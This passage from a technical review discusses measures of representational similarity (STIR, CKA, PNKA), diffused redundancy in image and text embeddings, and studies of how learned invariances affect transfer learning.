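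Nanda and colleagues' definitions assume that a layer compared with itself has a STIR of 1. This holds only if inversion finds close matches, and the study limited the search to 50 steps per image. If the matches are poor, a layer would score below 1 even against itself. Scoring each layer against itself would show how much of a low score between networks comes from poor matches rather than different invariances.

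### What CKA leaves out

CKA ignores any shift, rotation or uniform rescaling of a whole set of representations. This makes sense for comparing different networks, whose neurons have no common order or scale, but STIR compares two sets of outputs from the same network. Suppose that inversion raised the second number of every pair by 10. For the tested network that outputs both numbers, (3, 5) would become (3, 15) and (4, 7) would become (4, 17). Every output would change, but STIR would still be 1 because the arrangement of the pairs would stay the same.

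Something similar could happen with images if leftover noise shifted all representations in the same direction. Such a shift probably does not explain the high scores of adversarially trained pairs, since both networks put about 90% of the IRIs in the same class. A direct measure of distance would settle this, such as the distance between m₂'s representations of an image and its IRI, relative to the usual distance between its representations of different images.

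*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the usual way of estimating CKA inflates scores when the sample is small. Corrected versions exist, but in *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased, and propose a related distance that can be estimated without bias. The inflation is worst when a layer has more neurons than the sample has images. The 2022 paper gives the uncorrected formula, and early layers of image networks often have many thousands of neurons, so part of the high STIR in early layers may come from the estimator.

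A low CKA can mislead as well. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function but have a linear CKA close to zero because they duplicate different features. For example, if one network has many copies of one number and the other has many copies of another, their similarity tables mostly reflect different numbers.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) survey more than 50 measures in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. They warn that changing a single image's representation can strongly affect CKA, and that scores between the extremes are hard to interpret. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.95 sounds almost perfect but corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees.

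STIR works with any similarity measure, so one could replace CKA, but no alternative is clearly better. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared 24 measures on six tests, such as whether a measure can tell networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on random ones. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure overall for images was based on how many of an image's nearest neighbours are the same in both representations. These rankings may not hold for STIR, because none of the six tests compares a network's responses to original and altered versions of the same images.

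### Scores for single images

CKA also condenses a whole sample into one number. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, developed a score for each image, called pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA). It uses the same two tables as CKA but compares them one row at a time:

PNKA(Y, Z, i) = cosine of the angle between row i of YYᵀ and row i of ZZᵀ

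Row i describes how image i relates to all the others, so the score is high when those relations are similar in both representations.

Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of standard ResNet18s on CIFAR10 from different random starts. Such pairs have a CKA above 0.9, but on average about 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. The cutoff is arbitrary, but low-scoring images tend to be difficult. The two networks disagreed most often on these images, and at least one usually misclassified them. When the group altered a tenth of the test images, the altered ones scored lower than the rest.

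The link between similarity and agreement may not hold for other networks. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich measured the similarity of robust ImageNet networks separately on images where the networks agreed and images where they disagreed. Three of their four measures gave slightly higher similarity where the networks disagreed, and the fourth, based on nearest neighbours, gave slightly lower similarity. The two studies differ in dataset, training and architecture, so it is unclear which of these explains the conflict.

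Kolling and colleagues used PNKA to compare different networks on the same images, not to compare one network's responses to images with its responses to their IRIs. If PNKA replaced CKA in STIR, it would show which images account for a low score, but it would still be unaffected by rotation or uniform rescaling of the representations.

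## How features are spread over a layer, and when invariance helps

Inversion and STIR show which differences a network ignores, but not how it stores the information it keeps or whether ignoring a difference is useful. The group studied these two questions in two later papers, neither of which tests people. The first, *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023), found that a random part of a layer often does almost as well as the whole layer.

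### Linear probes and the redundancy measure

A linear probe is a single linear layer that researchers train on top of a frozen network to perform a new task. For each class, it multiplies every number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Only these weights change during training, so the probe's accuracy depends on what the representation already contains.

Nanda and colleagues picked neurons at random from the penultimate layer of networks trained on ImageNet, then trained probes on those neurons alone. The new tasks were to classify images from CIFAR10, CIFAR100, and datasets of 37 pet breeds and 102 kinds of flowers.

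They hypothesize that many random subsets of a layer's neurons carry the information a task needs, provided the subsets are large enough. This is a stronger claim than that some of the neurons are unnecessary. Suppose a task needs a single number. If only one of 100 neurons carries it, the other 99 are unnecessary, but a random choice of ten neurons will miss it nine times out of ten, whereas any choice works if all 100 carry it.

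The measure of diffused redundancy, DR, is the share of neurons that one can discard at random and still keep a chosen fraction δ of the full layer's performance:

DR = 1 − f / (number of neurons in the layer)

Here f is the smallest subset size at which random subsets of neurons average at least δ times the accuracy of the full layer. The table shows DR for δ = 0.9.

| Network | Neurons | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Flowers | Pets |
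|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 (a transformer) | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

For ResNet50, a DR of 0.90 on CIFAR10 means that about 205 randomly chosen neurons reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy. On Flowers, a DR of 0.20 means that it takes about 1,640. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more neurons. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because CIFAR100 has almost as many classes as Flowers, yet ResNet50 needs only half of the layer's neurons for CIFAR100.

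The estimates are coarse. A layer has far too many subsets to test, so the group tested five random subsets at each of a few sizes. Every value in the table is one of six levels, with none between 0.20 and 0.50.

### Why random neurons are enough

The group first used CKA to compare random subsets of the layer's neurons. In an adversarially trained ResNet50, two subsets that each held 10% of the neurons had a CKA of about 0.8. In a standard ResNet50, each subset needed 20% of the neurons to reach the same score.

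They then compared random neurons with principal components, the directions in which the representations vary most. The first k components keep as much of the variation as any k directions can. Probes on principal components did better than probes on random neurons below about 20% of the layer's size, but hardly better above it. Nanda and colleagues infer that a large enough random subset captures roughly as much variation as possible. Similar accuracy does not prove this, since two sets of numbers can be equally useful for a task while keeping different amounts of variation.

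Random projections, in which each new number is a random mixture of all the neurons, did clearly worse than random neurons. The group concludes that keeping the neurons as the network learned them matters. However, they trained all probes with the same learning-rate schedule, which may have suited the projections less well. By contrast, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, cite a comparison of ways to shorten text representations in which random projections were the most consistently effective.

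Nanda argues in his dissertation, *Foundations of Trustworthy Deep Learning* (2024), that diffused redundancy challenges the belief that individual neurons learn separate, meaningful concepts. It is evidence that the concepts aren't separate, but each neuron could still learn a meaningful one. If ten neurons all responded to fur, each would have a clear meaning, and a random subset of the layer's neurons would still probably include one of them.

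### Width and training

Nanda and colleagues measured redundancy in 30 networks, which differed in architecture, training images and loss function. Redundancy depended heavily on the width of the layer. They compared the usual ResNet50 with versions trained with a narrower penultimate layer, and redundancy fell as the layer shrank. In a layer of only eight neurons, the probe needed nearly all of them.

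The table suggests one reason why wide layers score higher. On CIFAR10, all five networks need about 100 to 205 random neurons, although their layers differ more than tenfold in width. But width is not the only factor, since ResNet50 and WideResNet50-2 are equally wide and differ on every task.

Matryoshka training teaches a network to put the most useful information first, so that the first 8, 16 or 32 numbers in its representation also work on their own. Randomly chosen neurons from such a network also did well, and the first neurons did better than random ones only when the probe used very few neurons. Takeshita and colleagues later found the same for text. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether they used Matryoshka training, and the training helped only when they cut about 80% or more of the representation. With smaller cuts, the ordinary networks usually did better.

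The group also tried dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so should force a network to spread information out. Redundancy hardly changed, whether dropout was weak or strong. They conjecture that redundancy results naturally from having a wide layer.

Training still affects redundancy. Transformers trained on ImageNet21k had more redundancy than those trained on the usual, smaller ImageNet. Adversarially trained ResNet50s had more than standard ones, especially when the adversarial changes were limited by their total size across the image. Adversarially trained networks also scored highly in the human surveys, but Nanda and colleagues do not claim that either property causes the other. DR compares each network with its own full layer, so a network can also score higher because its full layer is less useful for the task and therefore easier to match.

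### Which classes lose accuracy

If the full layer gets 90% of images right, a subset that keeps 90% of that accuracy gets 81% right and makes almost twice as many errors. Nanda and colleagues used the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, to examine how evenly these errors are spread over the classes. The index is 0 if all classes have the same accuracy and rises as their accuracies become more unequal.

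The index rose for every network and task as the group removed neurons. In some ranges, it was slightly higher for the Matryoshka network than for others with the same overall accuracy. The group warns that removing neurons to save computation could be unfair.

The index alone is weak evidence for this, because it divides the differences between classes by their average accuracy. If two classes have accuracies of 90% and 80% and both lose 40 points, the index rises from 0.03 to 0.06 even though the losses are equal. The accuracies of the individual classes, which the group plotted as a check, are better evidence. They start out nearly even, and then a few classes lose much more than the rest. With very few neurons, the probe gives almost all images the same few labels. The classes are kinds of objects, so whether groups of people would be affected depends on the application.

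### Redundancy in text representations

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) later found similar redundancy in text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, they tested six networks on 26 search and classification tasks. Removing a random half of the numbers generally reduced performance by less than 10%.

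They doubt that repeated information is the reason. As they trained two networks further, the numbers in the embeddings became less correlated, but halving the embeddings did no more damage than before. They also found many numbers whose removal slightly improved the results, including 430 of 1,024 in one network on classification tasks, so a random cut would remove both helpful and harmful numbers. But each removal changed that network's average score by less than 0.001, so some of these effects may be noise. Removing one number at a time is also a poor test for redundancy, because losing one of several copies of a feature makes little difference.

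Redundancy varies greatly between networks. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), cutting embeddings to 128 numbers lowered one network's classification score by about 0.8 points and another's by about 13, although the first network's embeddings were cut by a larger proportion. Redundancy also varies between tasks, as it does for images. In *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), heavy compression did little harm to classification and generally harmed search most.

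The 2025 study by Takeshita and colleagues also found a limit when they removed half of the last representation in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that writes text. Its score fell from 68% to about 58% on multiple-choice questions, but from 76% to about 1% on school mathematics problems. Unlike a linear probe, the model's output layer was not trained on the reduced representation. The model also has to write out its answers to the mathematics problems, so small errors may build up from word to word.

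### Images with known transformations

A layer has to discard the right information as well as store information. In the second paper, *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024), Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi studied how a network's invariances affect its use on a new task.

Ordinary photographs are unsuitable for this. CIFAR10, for example, labels a cat as a cat but does not record its position or pose. The researchers therefore built a set of artificial images called Transforms-2D, each showing one of 61 objects, such as a banana or a sock, on one of 867 nature backgrounds. They used only one photograph of each object and altered it with 18 types of transformation, including rotation, colour changes and blur. Apart from the background, two images of the same object therefore differ only in ways the researchers chose.

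They measured how strongly a network g reacts to a transformation with a sensitivity score:

sensitivity = average of ‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ / average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The images x₁ and x₂ show the same object on the same background but with different transformations, while x and x′ are any two images from the set. A score of 0 means complete invariance, and a score of 1 means the transformation changes the representation as much as swapping the image for another one would. Because the score uses distances directly, it also detects uniform shifts of the representations, which CKA misses.

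### Invariance compared with other factors

In the main experiment, the authors trained networks in pairs and tested them on a new task, such as recognising objects that are rotated, blurred or reduced to a few colours. The first network had learned to classify other objects under the same three transformations. The second had learned the same objects as the first, but under three different transformations, such as shifting, rescaling and inverting the colours. The authors then froze both networks and trained linear probes for the new task.

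They repeated this with 1,000 to 500,000 training images, five architectures, and varying overlap between the training objects and those in the new task. The two networks in each pair did about equally well on their original tasks. On the new task, even the worst network trained with the right transformations beat the best one trained with the wrong ones. Invariance made a bigger difference than the number of images or the architecture. The choice of objects mattered about as much as invariance, but only for networks with the wrong invariances.

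The right invariances helped less on real photographs. The researchers applied the same transformations to CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, trained on half the classes and tested on the other half. The right transformations improved accuracy by 10% to 20% in most cases, comparable to the effect of architecture or the choice of classes. The number of training images mattered as much or more. On CIFAR10, it took roughly 20 times as many images to make up for the wrong invariances. A network with the wrong invariances and 4,500 images per class beat one with the right invariances and 200 images per class, but not one with the right invariances and 1,000 images per class.

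In his dissertation, *On Fairness, Invariance and Memorization in Machine Decision and Deep Learning Algorithms*, Speicher (2024) calls invariance more important than many other factors. This claim fits the results on artificial images better than those on photographs. The authors point out that the comparison on photographs is less clean, because adding pictures of cars also shows a network more angles and colours, which teaches it further invariances.

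The benefit also depends on whether the network is frozen. When the researchers then trained the whole network on the new task, the right invariances still helped on the artificial images with only 200 examples, but the advantage shrank with 2,000.

### Extra, missing and harmful invariances

The authors trained networks on growing sets of one to eight transformations and tested each network on every set. Networks that had learned all the transformations a new task required reached almost 100% accuracy, even if they had learned others as well. Accuracy fell when one required transformation was missing, and fell further as more were missing.

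Invariances also carry over partly to new images. Networks had an average sensitivity of 0.14 to the transformation they were trained on, and 0.15 when the objects were new. On CIFAR10, their sensitivity rose to 0.37, not far below the 0.44 of networks trained without any transformation.

An extra invariance does harm when it removes information that is needed for the new task. To show this, the researchers pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR10 photographs, so that each picture had two possible labels, the class of the photograph and the object. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of linear probes predicting each label on these pictures. Guessing would give 10%.

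| Images in first training | Label learned first | Photograph class | Pasted object |
|---|---|---|---|
| photographs only | photograph class | 89 | 56 |
| photographs with objects | photograph class | 97 | 15 |
| photographs with objects | pasted object | 13 | 100 |
| objects on black | pasted object | 28 | 25 |

The first network, trained on images without the objects, was much better at telling them apart than the second, whose training images all contained them. The second had learned to ignore the objects because they did not help it predict the class. Its sensitivity to a change of object was 0.08, compared with 0.21 for the first. Networks became much less able to identify the objects even when only some of the training images contained them.

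The last network in the table failed for a different reason. It had been trained on the objects, but only against a black background, so it had never learned to ignore backgrounds.

So no set of invariances is right for every task. Ignoring colour helps a network recognise cars, but makes it bad at telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. This supports Feather and colleagues' reason for their naming task, which was that a network may rightly ignore some differences that people see.

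Speicher and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately use harmful invariances to make a model hard to adapt to dangerous uses. But they showed the harm only with frozen networks. Their results from training whole networks suggest that someone with enough data could make the model sensitive again to what it had learned to ignore.
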